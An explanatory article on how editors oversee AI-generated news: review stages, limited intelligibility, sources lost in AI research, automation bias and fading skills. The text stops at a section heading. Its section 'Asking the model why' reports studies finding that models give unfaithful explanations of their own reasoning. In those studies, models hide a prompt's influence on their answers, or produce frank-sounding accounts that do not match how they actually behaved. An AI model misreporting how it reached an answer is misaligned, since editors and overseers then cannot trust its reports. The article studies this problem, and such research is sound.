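# Human oversight of AI-generated journalism: review, control, responsibility and power

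## AI text in the newsroom and the people who check it

Human oversight of AI-generated journalism means that a person checks, corrects or refuses text that an AI system has written or rewritten, usually before a news organisation publishes it. Publishers commonly promise this oversight. McClatchy, the American newspaper chain that publishes the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*, says that humans review all its AI-assisted work before publication, according to TheWrap. The Massachusetts news site MassLive puts a note under most of its AI-drafted stories saying that it reviewed and edited them, according to Lewis, Zamith and Dodds's *Journalism in the Age of AI* (2026). Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* and found that almost every newsroom still counted human oversight as its main safeguard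 for generated text.

An editor who checks AI-generated copy is in a different position from one who checks a reporter's copy, even though the task resembles ordinary newspaper editing. The difference starts with how the text was produced.

### How the text comes about

A language model is a program that calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program's predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing, then adjust them further so that the output suits what people ask for. To produce an article, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and calculates again, hundreds of times.

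The model does not check its sentences against the facts at any point in that cycle. It produces a false date that fits the pattern by the same steps as a true one, and in the same confident prose. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, and Lewis and colleagues regard them as a fundamental flaw of the method, not a programming quirk. Giving the model reliable documents helps but does not eliminate the errors. In early 2025 BBC News published a test of chatbots that had access to its website. More than half of the answers had significant problems, and 13% included altered or apparently invented quotations. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates are out of date, but the word-by-word process behind the errors is still in use.

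Newsrooms had automated some writing long before this, by a different method. From 2014 the Associated Press used Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, to turn corporate earnings data into stories, and went from roughly 300 earnings stories a quarter to some 3,700. A template system like this contains prewritten sentences with gaps for data, and rules for choosing among them. For example, a rule might select a particular opening and insert the profit per share if that figure beats the forecast. An editor could read every rule and every sentence before the first story ran. Mistakes came from bad data or from cases nobody had foreseen, and correcting a rule prevented the same mistake in all later stories.

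A language model has no such list of rules to read. An editor can read the prompt (the instructions given to the model), but the prompt does not determine the exact wording, and the same prompt may produce different text the next time. Somebody therefore has to check every generated article, rather than checking the rules once as with templates, so the work of review grows with output.

### What newsrooms use it for

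Much of the AI use in newsrooms never appears in print. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, has a system that tracks state legislators and generates story ideas for its reporters. Michigan Public Radio automatically transcribes city council meetings so that reporters can follow those they cannot attend. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election, quotes a journalist at the newspaper Dagbladet who relied on the paper's AI tools to find out where the parties stood. Such research shapes a story before there is a draft to approve. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue from 16 interviews with media professionals that approval of the finished text therefore misses some important decisions.

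Drafting is more visible. A local reporter found more than 200 MassLive stories with notes saying AI had drafted them from supplied data. Many were harmless service items, such as where to watch a game. For another, about a woman accused of threatening to kill federal immigration agents, AI wrote the draft from the charging documents and a human editor approved it.

Newsrooms also use models to adapt existing stories. They use them to produce several headlines for an editor to choose from, condense articles into bullet points, translate them, and rewrite them for younger readers or another region. An AI-made adaptation of an existing story, whether a summary, a translation or a rewrite for a particular audience, is a generated version. One reported story can have a dozen generated versions, and each may contain its own mistake.

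*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent comparison of these uses. The consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026. For transcription and translation, 78% of respondents used AI in their daily production, compared with 21% to 40% for most other tasks. Fully autonomous use reached 10% in transcription and translation and was 4% or less everywhere else. Adoption was slowest in tasks such as drafting and image generation, where the audience sees mistakes and blames the journalist.

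### What editors did before

An editor's work traditionally began well before there was any text. Editors assigned stories or turned down reporters' proposals. The deputy editor-in-chief of Austria Presse Agentur, writing in the Reuters Institute's *Key AI concepts to grasp in a new hybrid journalism era* (2025), says a newsroom's daily choices include which sources to use or discard, which angle to take, and which audience to address. When the copy arrived, the editor could ask the reporter how they knew something, who else they had called, and why a paragraph was so vague. The reporter could answer because they had been there or made the calls.

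To verify a piece, journalists picked out the claims that needed checking, traced each to its origin, looked for primary documents and authoritative data, and decided whether to keep the claim, add context, rebut it or drop it. An editor might then rewrite the piece, send it back, hold it for a day or reject it.

Review of AI text should be compared with the editing that newsrooms actually do, not with an ideal version of it. *The Wall Street Journal* produced about 22,000 stories in 2000 and 38,000 in 2008, while its newsroom shrank by 13%, and publishers have laid off many of their copy editors and fact-checkers. Newsrooms also can't oversee AI text unless they know which text is AI-generated. In 2025 *Wired* published a freelance feature about couples who marry inside video games, which its editors had taken for genuine reporting. The text was AI-generated fiction, and the couples did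 not exist.

### One story, and where a person can step in

McClatchy's "content scaling agent" reworks stories that reporters have already written. It produces summaries under new headlines, versions for specific audiences, and roundups that combine several stories. TheWrap described its rollout across some of the chain's 30 markets in early 2026.

People make the most far-reaching choices before the AI generates any text. Someone at the company decides to buy or build the tool and sets what it may do. An editor then decides whether a particular story should have a second version, and for whom. A court story with a delicate legal qualification in its ninth paragraph may be a poor candidate for a four-sentence summary, and it is easiest to rule the summary out at this stage.

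If the tool allows it, a journalist can guide the text during generation by reading a first attempt, changing the instruction, supplying a missing document and trying again, or can discard the attempt and write the passage by hand. Some tools allow much of this, while others offer little more than a button for generating text. How much the journalist does at this stage largely determines whether the journalist or the machine is the main author.

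At the approval stage, the editor can compare the finished version with the original, correct it, and publish or reject it. Publishers usually mean this step when they refer to human review. Approval also covers labels, which vary among McClatchy's papers. One *Sacramento Bee* item ran as "edited by Sacramento Bee staff" and "produced with AI assistance", while the paper's reporters, in a dispute with management, have withheld their names from such pieces. Because editors run the tool, they can approve the new version without involving the reporter who knows the facts best.

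After publication, somebody can still correct the text, add a note or take it down, but by then people have read it and other sites may have copied it.

MassLive's court story went through the same stages, but its draft was based on charging documents, whereas a McClatchy version is based on an article that a reporter has researched. The editor who approved the MassLive draft was therefore responsible for much of what a reporter would normally have done first, including asking whether the documents gave the full picture and whether anyone had sought the other side.

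This kind of approval is commonly called human in the loop, meaning that a person must act, usually by approving or correcting, before an AI system's output takes effect. Engineers often use human *on* the loop for supervision of a system that publishes unless someone stops it. Quakebot, a template program at the *Los Angeles Times*, drafted a short report whenever the official data feed showed a large enough earthquake. When a 4.4-magnitude earthquake struck on 17 March 2014, its creator, Ken Schwencke, woke up, found the draft and published it within three minutes. If he had done nothing, it would have remained unpublished. *TIME* magazine's AI Agent, launched in November 2025, answers readers' questions and produces summaries and translations on request, so editors cannot read each response before the reader does. Staff can instead set limits in advance, monitor the output and switch the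 agent off.

In theory, overload delays stories when an editor is in the loop and lets them through when the editor is on the loop. But an editor in the loop can also clear the queue under pressure by approving everything in it, because the definition of human in the loop requires an action but no particular amount of attention. In Sharma's article, Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, also distinguishes between a human in the loop on a single generated item and one who looks across the whole output, where patterns show up that no single item reveals.

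### How much published news is AI-written

The most thorough count of AI text in newspapers is by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, about 9% in total.

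The share varied widely around the average. It was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic. Two ownership groups exceeded 15%, while two others stayed below 1%. The share was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, which may reflect small bilingual papers using AI to translate. Readers would rarely have known that AI was used. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven authors disclosed it.

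These are a detector's verdicts, and some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the detector. False alarms are probably not the main problem. Of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT's release, Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%, and an outside evaluation found a similar rate. Missed cases are harder to rule out. If *p* is the true share of AI text, *s* the fraction of AI text that the detector catches and *f* its rate of false alarms, then

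flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

With 9.1% flagged and a false positive rate *f* of 0.1%, the true share would be about 9% if the detector caught everything, or about 11% if it caught only 80% (a figure chosen for illustration). The "mixed" label shows that some passages read as machine-written, but not whether the model drafted the article or a reporter used it to polish three paragraphs, and no detector can tell whether an editor checked the piece.

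Russell and colleagues checked accuracy in a smaller sample of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second, so false claims got past whatever checks those papers had. These figures don't show how well review works, though, because flagged articles come disproportionately from small papers, which may have had nobody to spare for checking.

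There is no equally broad count of newspaper articles for 2026, and the closest estimate covers the whole web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimate corrects for detector errors, which vary with language, text length and type of site. The uncorrected counts of AI text are well above the corrected estimates, even for the years before language models were in general use. The 24% figure is not specific to journalism, since it includes sites for businesses such as hair salons and roofing contractors as well as news sites. Still, the rise across the web makes it unlikely that the newspaper share has stayed the same since the summer of 2025.

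AI use is far more common among journalists than AI text is in print. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 British journalists and found that by late 2024 more than half used AI professionally at least once a week. The data on use and on printed text come from different countries and dates, but the most likely reason for the gap is that so much of the use is for transcription and research. Ezra Eeman, who leads WAN-IFRA's work on AI, says in Gupta's *AI at work* (2026) that newsrooms are moving from trying out single tools to building AI into their editorial workflows.

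In the survey by Lambertini and colleagues, 57% of newsrooms had no AI representation among their journalists. This includes 34% with no dedicated AI lead and 23% with one only at executive level, outside the newsroom. In 22%, AI roles were part of the editorial team. The sample was not random. The organisers recruited by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, 43% of respondents were European, and newsrooms that answer such surveys may well be keener on AI than the rest. Formal rules also vary. Sharma found some newsrooms where journalists use ChatGPT with no policy at all, others with written guidelines, a committee and a human in the loop, and a few large organisations, including the BBC and the Finnish broadcaster YLE, with staff who work solely on responsible AI.

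## What an editor can and cannot see in AI output

A careful editor can read every word of an AI-generated article and still know little about how it was produced. The problem is limited intelligibility, the extent to which a person can understand what an AI system did and why, well enough to judge its output. An editor may understand the text well, the process behind it only partly, and the model hardly at all.

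An editor can check the text's figures against the documents, call the people it quotes, and notice when one paragraph contradicts another. The article contains almost no record of the process behind it, which includes the prompt, the sources the system retrieved and the material it dropped, though a tool could record most of this. Even the developers of the model, the trained network that produced the words, generally cannot tell why it produced one sentence and not another, although they can inspect all of its internal numbers.

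An editor with the charging documents could check every allegation in the draft of MassLive's court story. Depending on the tool, the editor might also be able to see the prompt. But nobody in a newsroom could tell why the model opened the draft with one detail and not another.

### The intelligibility problem

*AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (Jones, Jones and Luger, 2022) described journalists' limited understanding of AI as a problem for public service journalism before most newsrooms had any tool that could draft an article. The study drew on documents and interviews with 14 BBC journalists. AI was spreading through the BBC's news production while journalists' understanding lagged behind, and they filled the gap with "guesswork and imagination". The title refers to their sense that AI was throughout the systems they worked with, though they couldn't point to it. *Making news work* (Jones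 and Jones, 2024) also reports this feeling at the BBC. People in that position will find it hard to question a system's output or ask for a different system.

The three researchers returned to the subject in a chapter of D'Arma, Michalis and colleagues' *Challenges and Developments in Public Service Journalism* (2025), where they define a system as intelligible if journalists understand it well enough to act deliberately, for example by rejecting an output or refusing to use AI for a task. By this definition, an editor doesn't need to understand the mathematics of neural networks, but does need to know, say, that the summarising tool tends to drop qualifications.

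They give three reasons why AI is hard to understand. The term covers so many technologies that colleagues mean different things by it, and some of their ideas come from films. Designers hide the AI behind smooth interfaces, so a journalist who presses a transcription button sees no model at work. And many systems are black boxes, which means people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between.

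A newsroom's contract with an AI supplier could in principle require it to disclose data and algorithms it keeps secret, and training helps journalists who lack the technical background. Neither would tell an editor why a large language model produced a given sentence, because the model's designers don't know that either.

The original evidence is thin and getting old, since it comes from 14 people at one unusually well-resourced broadcaster before ChatGPT was released. Two of the three researchers also worked there. People can still use AI without realizing it, because suppliers now build generative features into ordinary office software, though anyone who types a prompt into a chatbot knows they are using AI. Encouragingly, the later chapter, based on work at the BBC up to 2023, reports that journalists in its workshops came to think they could influence the technology once they had time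 to discuss it with technical colleagues. That fits the 2022 paper's claim that the problem is sociocultural as well as technical.

*Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) distinguishes transparency, which means releasing information about a system, from explainability, which means conveying it so that a particular person can follow it. A forty-page technical record might be transparent but useless to an editor who can't follow it. Cools interviewed 22 people at the BBC in late 2023 and found that the organisation had published principles on both but had not clearly settled which departments were responsible for carrying them out. The study excluded generative AI because the BBC did not then let staff use tools such as ChatGPT for their work.

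### Sources that never reach the journalist

AI can influence a story before anyone starts writing it. *Incorporation of journalistic approaches into algorithm design* (2025) points out that software which alerts journalists to possible stories affects what they treat as news, often without making clear how it selects them. Chatbots extend this to research in general, and Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of the consequences.

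Ten of the 16 interviewees worked in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. They included reporters, producers, managers and technical staff, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. A journalist at a Chinese commercial news organisation said she used to type queries into Google one by one. She now has ChatGPT or Claude organise the background first, to get a rough idea of the story and of angles others have missed, but she finds the tools often make mistakes.

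The researchers draw on such accounts to distinguish four layers of sources, each narrower than the last. The first contains all the sources that exist, including original interviews and local knowledge that nobody has put online. The second contains those the system can retrieve, given the languages it covers and the platforms it can access. The third contains the sources and viewpoints it presents, which depend partly on the wording of the question. The fourth contains those the journalist selects. The same journalist ran into the limits of the middle layers when she wanted Arabic material on a Middle Eastern foundation and her AI tool could not find any. On another occasion, she researched a topic she had covered before and got back only her own earlier articles.

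The researchers gave GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 four research tasks at the end of October 2026 to see how information disappears. One task was to find until what year a groundwater permit for the Böklunder plant was valid and how much water it allowed the plant to extract. The answer, 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres a year, was in a freely accessible investigation by the German news organisation CORRECTIV. GPT-6 and Claude returned messages that they could not find the figures. Gemini returned 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres, both wrong. All three systems gave the right figures when given a link to the article, but only a journalist who already knows about the investigation can supply that link.

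Two tasks concerned material on closed platforms: a Facebook post by Brisbane City Council about kerbside waste collection and a WeChat article about a cooperation agreement. Although the systems were given the links, five of the six responses were acknowledgements that the system had no access, some with related material marked as unconfirmed. The sixth, from Gemini, was an unsourced account of a suspended collection.

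The remaining task used a study of the June 2023 heat waves in northern China, which estimated 1,036 excess deaths in its main analysis and 1,308 under different assumptions in a supplementary table. The researchers asked for the supplementary estimate. All three systems found the study, but none supplied the number. When the researchers provided a link, only GPT-6 supplied it. A draft that used the main figure instead would have been accurate and correctly sourced, and an editor who checked it against the paper's main text would have found nothing wrong.

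The four tasks were hand-picked, so they show how omissions can happen but not how often. There was also no comparison with an ordinary search engine, and many journalists never look past the first page of results. But a results page lists some alternatives, whereas a synthesised answer does not show what it left out. The test questions also made failure unusually easy to notice, because each asked for a definite fact. If someone asks a chatbot for "background on industrial water use" and it omits the CORRECTIV investigation, there is nothing in the answer to show that it is missing.

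Nine interviewees had come across limitations of this kind, including incomplete searches and summaries that left out important context. Most treated them as faults in the tool, to be fixed with a better prompt or by doing the work themselves. That is sensible for errors an editor can see, but a reworded prompt may not turn up a source that nobody suspects exists. AI research can also widen the range of sources. One editor at a public broadcaster remarked that journalists, too, fall into routines and keep calling the same experts.

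### What a shorter version leaves out

An editor who reviews a generated version is in a better position, since they can compare it with the original. Yu and colleagues tested how much of the original such versions keep. They took 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China and had four models adapt each for five audiences: young people who get their news from social media, radio listeners over 65, non-native readers at intermediate (B1) level, readers in a small town, and specialists. The German and English versions had a target length of 120 to 180 words. Each model did every adaptation twice, once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to change only the form and keep the facts, the attributions, the degree of certainty and the balance between positions, which produced 480 versions in total.

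No omission changed an article's main idea, according to an automated evaluator whose verdicts agreed with human ones on all 40 versions that the researchers checked. But the models kept only roughly three quarters of the 31 pieces of information that a researcher and a journalist had identified as necessary for understanding the reports, two to four per article. The share ranged from 70.8% for Qwen3-32B to 80.3% for DeepSeek Flash. Instructing the models to preserve meaning raised it by only 5 to 6 percentage points on average, so about a fifth of the essential information was still missing. For example, when DeepSeek rewrote a report on turning vacant buildings into affordable housing, its version for young readers left out the fact that safety requirements would remain in force, while its version for B1 readers kept it.

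To measure such differences between audiences, the researchers used the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (essential units that both versions keep ÷ essential units that at least one version keeps).

Suppose the housing report contains three essential units: the city will convert the buildings, the flats will be affordable, and the safety rules still apply. The specialists' version keeps all three, but the B1 version leaves out the safety rules. Two units appear in both versions and three appear in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Gemini's versions for these two audiences had a similar mean distance of 0.323, its widest for any pair of audiences. Averaged over all pairs, the four models' distances ranged from 0.212 to 0.292.

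Two versions can have a distance of zero even if both are missing the same part of the original. If both had dropped the safety rules, for example, they would have kept identical units and their distance would have been zero. Comparing the versions with each other therefore can't replace comparing each one with the original.

The percentages need some caution. A second automated evaluator decided whether each unit had survived. It agreed with human judgement in 91.3% of 103 cases, but the researchers had used the same cases to adjust its threshold, so that figure is probably a little high. Each article has so few units that a single omission removes between a quarter and a half of the total score. More importantly, no journalists wrote versions of the same length for comparison, and anybody who cuts a long report to 150 words has to drop something. The test gives editors a good reason to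 look for missing qualifications, but it does not establish that models are worse at condensing than people are.

A newsroom can make most of the process visible for this kind of work. The trade article *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (NewscastStudio, 2025) describes a pilot in which BBC journalists produce bullet-point summaries with a single approved prompt and review each one before publication. The editor knows the prompt and the source, and can find omissions by comparing the summary with the original. The remaining obstacle is volume. A manager at a German broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that nobody could read every bit of "a thousand versions".

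### Asking the model why

An editor can ask a chatbot why it picked one source over another, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the chatbot made the choice. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model computes its explanation separately, after the answer and with the answer as part of its input. Nothing guarantees that this second computation draws on whatever led to the answer. It may reconstruct a plausible story from the finished text, as an outsider could.

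Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. How plausible an explanation sounds doesn't show whether it is faithful, so they test it by experiment. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change one thing in the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cause. A newsroom could do the same by having a model draft a story from ten documents about a failed building project, then draft it again from the same documents plus a remark that the editor suspects the mayor. If only the second draft blames the mayor, and its explanation cites the documents but not the remark, the explanation is unfaithful.

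Models often fail tests of this type. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that models given a suggested answer in the prompt often produce a derivation leading to it without mentioning the suggestion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded questions too, not just on prompts that could be considered traps. It was less common, but still present, in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers similar findings and adds that written-out reasoning can look faithful while omitting a key factor.

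A newer experiment, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), shows why a frank-sounding explanation deserves no special trust. Six frontier models judged which answer a teenager had written, then explained their choices after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations. In 68 of 114 sessions they contained some form of the word "stereotype", for instance in an admission that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Yet it was also the model most subject to that bias. An editor who read such a fluent account of a mistake might well conclude that the model had understood it.

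The evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models rewrite an input so that their own answer to it would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models did much better, gaining about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. A model that can do this has some usable information about what its decision depends on. But the task has a definite answer that either changes or doesn't, unlike choosing an angle for a feature. The measurements are also disputed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, and that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

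The failure rate for current models in editorial work is unknown and may be falling. Whatever the rate, an editor cannot tell a true explanation from an invented one just by reading it. An explanation can still be useful if it supplies claims to check. For example, somebody can verify "The council's report is more recent" in a minute. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, worry about explanations that are harder to check, such as the assurance that a framing serves the public interest or that the selected sources ensure balance. They see these as justifications rather than records of a decision, and think journalists may cite them as evidence of their own diligence.

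### Can an editor see inside a reporter?

Editors can't directly observe a reporter's thinking, just as they can't see how an AI system produces a draft. Reporters forget why they dropped a paragraph and, like AI systems, make up respectable reasons afterwards. If editors can responsibly publish reporters' work despite this, it seems arbitrary to object to AI output on the same grounds.

This is largely right as an argument about models. Hardly anyone in a newsroom needs an account of a network's internal numbers. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted automated tools to show their evidence, much as colleagues do when they cross-check each other before publication. A Polish fact-checker, for example, asked for timestamps and screenshots from a suspect video. Some would even have accepted an explanation that did not represent the tool's inner workings, if they and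 their readers could follow it.

The argument is weaker when it comes to the process. A good editor can check the notes and recordings a reporter made during the work, before anyone demanded a justification, and can ring the named sources. The editor therefore doesn't rely on the reporter's introspection. When a language model works from documents, there are no interviewees to ring, so the editor can only go back to the documents.

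A reporter's answers to an editor's questions may be mistaken or dishonest, but they normally come from memory of the event, and other people can often confirm them. A model can draw only on the contents of the session. Its reply is a guess if those contents don't include its searches. If they do, the reply may well be accurate, but the editor could read the searches directly.

Reporters and AI models are more comparable when it comes to track records. An editor may know that one reporter is excellent on courts but careless with percentages. Newsrooms could build a similar record for a model, and in some respects a better one, because they can run the same model on hundreds of test articles. But AI companies can change their models at will, as the Jones chapter in D'Arma and colleagues' volume notes, and the old test results may not hold for the new version.

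A byline by itself provides none of these things, as *Wired* discovered after publishing a feature about couples who did not exist. AI output can also be easier to trace to evidence than published human journalism. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) presents a system that turns datasets into stories and attaches the underlying evidence to its statements. A checker could trace 93% of the system's visible claims to evidence, against 25% of those in published articles by people. The comparison is biased towards the system because newspapers don't publish their code, so the checker had to reconstruct their calculations, while an editor in the newsroom could have asked for the spreadsheet. A traceable claim can also be false. Even so, this system gives an editor more to check than a data reporter who works without documentation.

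Source links are the most common attempt to give editors something comparable. An editor who opens them can check what the text includes. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees found that a promising source was an obscure outlet reposting someone else's material. But links don't show what the text leaves out. A junior journalist in China told Yu and colleagues that he or she could demonstrate that "every sentence in my article has a source", which would be equally true of an article that left out the other side.

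A full log would go further and record the prompt, the search queries, the documents retrieved, the passages used and the model version. An editor could then see whether the CORRECTIV investigation had turned up in a search and been dropped, or had never turned up. Yu and colleagues could not tell, because the consumer versions they used did not give them access to retrieval and ranking decisions. A log would show what the system discarded, but not why, and it would contain no trace of a source that the system never retrieved. Only someone who already knows the subject, typically a reporter who has covered it for years, would notice that such a source was missing.

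Where logs are kept also depends on which tool the journalist used. An editor at a German public broadcaster told the researchers that her employer's approved AI tool is very good but doesn't cover all her needs. She also uses her own AI assistant at work, and any record of those sessions is in her private account.

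## How well people catch errors in text they did not write

A wrong date or an invented quotation is there in the text, so an editor can in principle find it. How often editors actually do so can be expressed as a catch rate:

catch rate = errors the reviewer corrects ÷ errors in the text when the reviewer receives it.

Newsrooms can count the corrections their editors make, but they usually don't know what share of all errors those corrections represent, because missed errors come to light only if a reader complains. If editors fix one summary in ten, the tool may be getting one in ten wrong, or it may be getting one in five wrong while the editors miss half of them.

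Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI checkers on psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. Each checker caught between 30 and 71 of them, and the seven that every checker missed were all omissions. A newsroom could test its editors the same way, but it would also need to count the correct sentences they mistakenly changed, since reviewers can add errors too.

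### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person accepts something false that the machine produced, such as an invented figure. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine missed it too. For example, an editor who checks only the passages a tool has highlighted might miss a libel elsewhere.

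People can miss errors for reasons other than carelessness. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributes overreliance on machines to how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks will take attention away from whatever seems to be going well.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still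 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The percentages don't apply to news editing. The researchers made up the suggestions, and almost a third of those after the first ten were wrong. Classifying a mammogram also takes judgement, whereas an editor can look up a date. The ten correct suggestions at the start are more relevant, because a newsroom pilot that goes well gives editors the same kind of first impression. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experience with a system strongly affects how they use it later.

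Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to checking copy. They recruited 2,784 Americans online and asked each to check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Requiring some participants to correct any figure they flagged as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of success was a person's attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier, with people who were sceptical of AI detecting errors more reliably than those who were enthusiastic about it.

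Many newsroom tools probably create the same imbalance, because an editor can approve a summary with one click but must rewrite one they reject. The participants, however, were crowdworkers with no professional reputation to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A journalist who fears a public correction may well take more care than someone paid to check emissions tables, though nobody knows how much more.

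People can also be too suspicious. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall. An editor who once missed an invented quotation might rewrite every AI draft completely, which would use up the time the tool was supposed to save and might not make the text more accurate.

### What happened when journalists did the checking

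The closest evidence on journalists comes from Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*. For 14 weeks they ran a small newsroom in which five journalism students turned articles into short social media videos, with a faculty member as their editor. A tool based on GPT-4, a 2023 model, suggested characters and wrote scripts, and the students typically rewrote about half of each script. In a separate four-week study, two professional television journalists each made three videos with the same tool.

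The editor found six major and eight minor problems in the professionals' videos. Four of the major and five of the minor ones came from the AI, and the journalists had filmed them without noticing. In one script a character talked about "training" railings. The editor asked the journalist whether this was a local expression, and the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

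The study covered only two journalists and six videos, so it is more of an anecdote than a measurement. Most of the problems concerned style, such as empty dialogue and confusing character names, and none was a false claim about the news. Wang and colleagues did not count the errors that the journalists fixed before filming, so it is impossible to calculate a catch rate. They suggest that the journalists deferred to the AI because, although experienced in journalism, they were new to making this kind of video and treated the AI as the expert. After coaching from the editor, neither journalist's third video needed any edits.

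*The GenAI Catch-22* describes a quiz that the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 published before the 2025 election to match voters with parties. People completed it 918,000 times. A student intern had built it with the help of two AI tools. She said she asked follow-up questions whenever something looked wrong to her, but not consistently when it looked right, and four or five errors ended up in the quiz.

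That method depends on the reviewer being able to recognise an error. One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which seemed neutral to the intern. An economics journalist who read the quiz before publication recognised it as a term that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use in their arguments, and the intern removed it. At the public broadcaster NRK, the most experienced quiz maker in the study noticed serious errors in the AI's suggestions and stopped using the tool because correcting them took longer than doing the work himself.

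A second reader helps only if they check some things independently. The journalist who made Dagbladet's quiz knew that colleagues had looked at it before publication, but not whether they had used AI to do so. If they had used the same model, it might have repeated its mistake.

At Cleveland's *Plain Dealer*, reporters collect quotes and information, an AI system drafts the story, and a rewrite editor and the reporter both verify the draft, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They have found that quotations are what the AI is most likely to get wrong. The newsroom says that errors come up but none has reached publication, though it can only vouch for the errors that somebody noticed. Still, one of the two people checking each quotation is the reporter who heard it, who is likely to notice if it is wrong.

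### Rare errors and fading skills

As AI tools improve and make fewer errors, reviewers may become less likely to catch each one that remains, so review may not become easier.

Error rates differ greatly between tools and tasks. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles by three web browsers. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. A language model made these judgements, with some human validation, and the remaining sentences include some it could not verify and some that were false. A five-sentence summary would therefore have almost one sentence to query on average, and people who keep finding problems have good reason to keep checking.

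Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* describes a hypothetical editor who reads AI summaries all day and finds nothing wrong for a month. She keeps reading, but with less and less attention, and when the one bad summary in a thousand arrives, she no longer expects it. Research on attention would predict this behaviour. She is losing what psychologists call vigilance, the capacity to sustain attention to something that rarely happens.

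Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps up people's skills, yet leaves them responsible for noticing when the machine goes wrong and taking over. In journalism, an editor who has not written a court report for five years might have to spot a subtle legal mistake in one. *The GenAI Catch-22* takes its title from this problem. Newsrooms rely on human expertise to supervise AI, but extensive use of AI may erode that expertise.

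Most of the evidence that automation weakens people's skills comes from outside journalism. In 2013 American regulators urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because automation had eroded their skills. The Social Europe article also describes an experiment in which Turkish secondary-school students practised maths with an AI tutor. They did very well during practice, but in the exam, without the tutor, they did worse than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. This suggests that it matters whether an AI tool writes a young journalist's paragraph or prompts them to find what is missing from it, though schoolchildren learning maths are a distant comparison.

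Nobody has yet shown such a decline in a newsroom. Wang and colleagues saw none in 14 weeks, though they add that the result might have been different after a year. *The GenAI Catch-22* is based on interviews with nine people over ten months, which can't measure changes in skill. Its TV2 example doesn't show a loss of skill either, because the intern said she had never known much about economic policy. She got the job because TV2 needed its experienced political journalists for other tasks. AI can lead managers to decide that a job no longer requires certain skills long before it erodes those skills in anyone.

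### When the reviewer wrote the original

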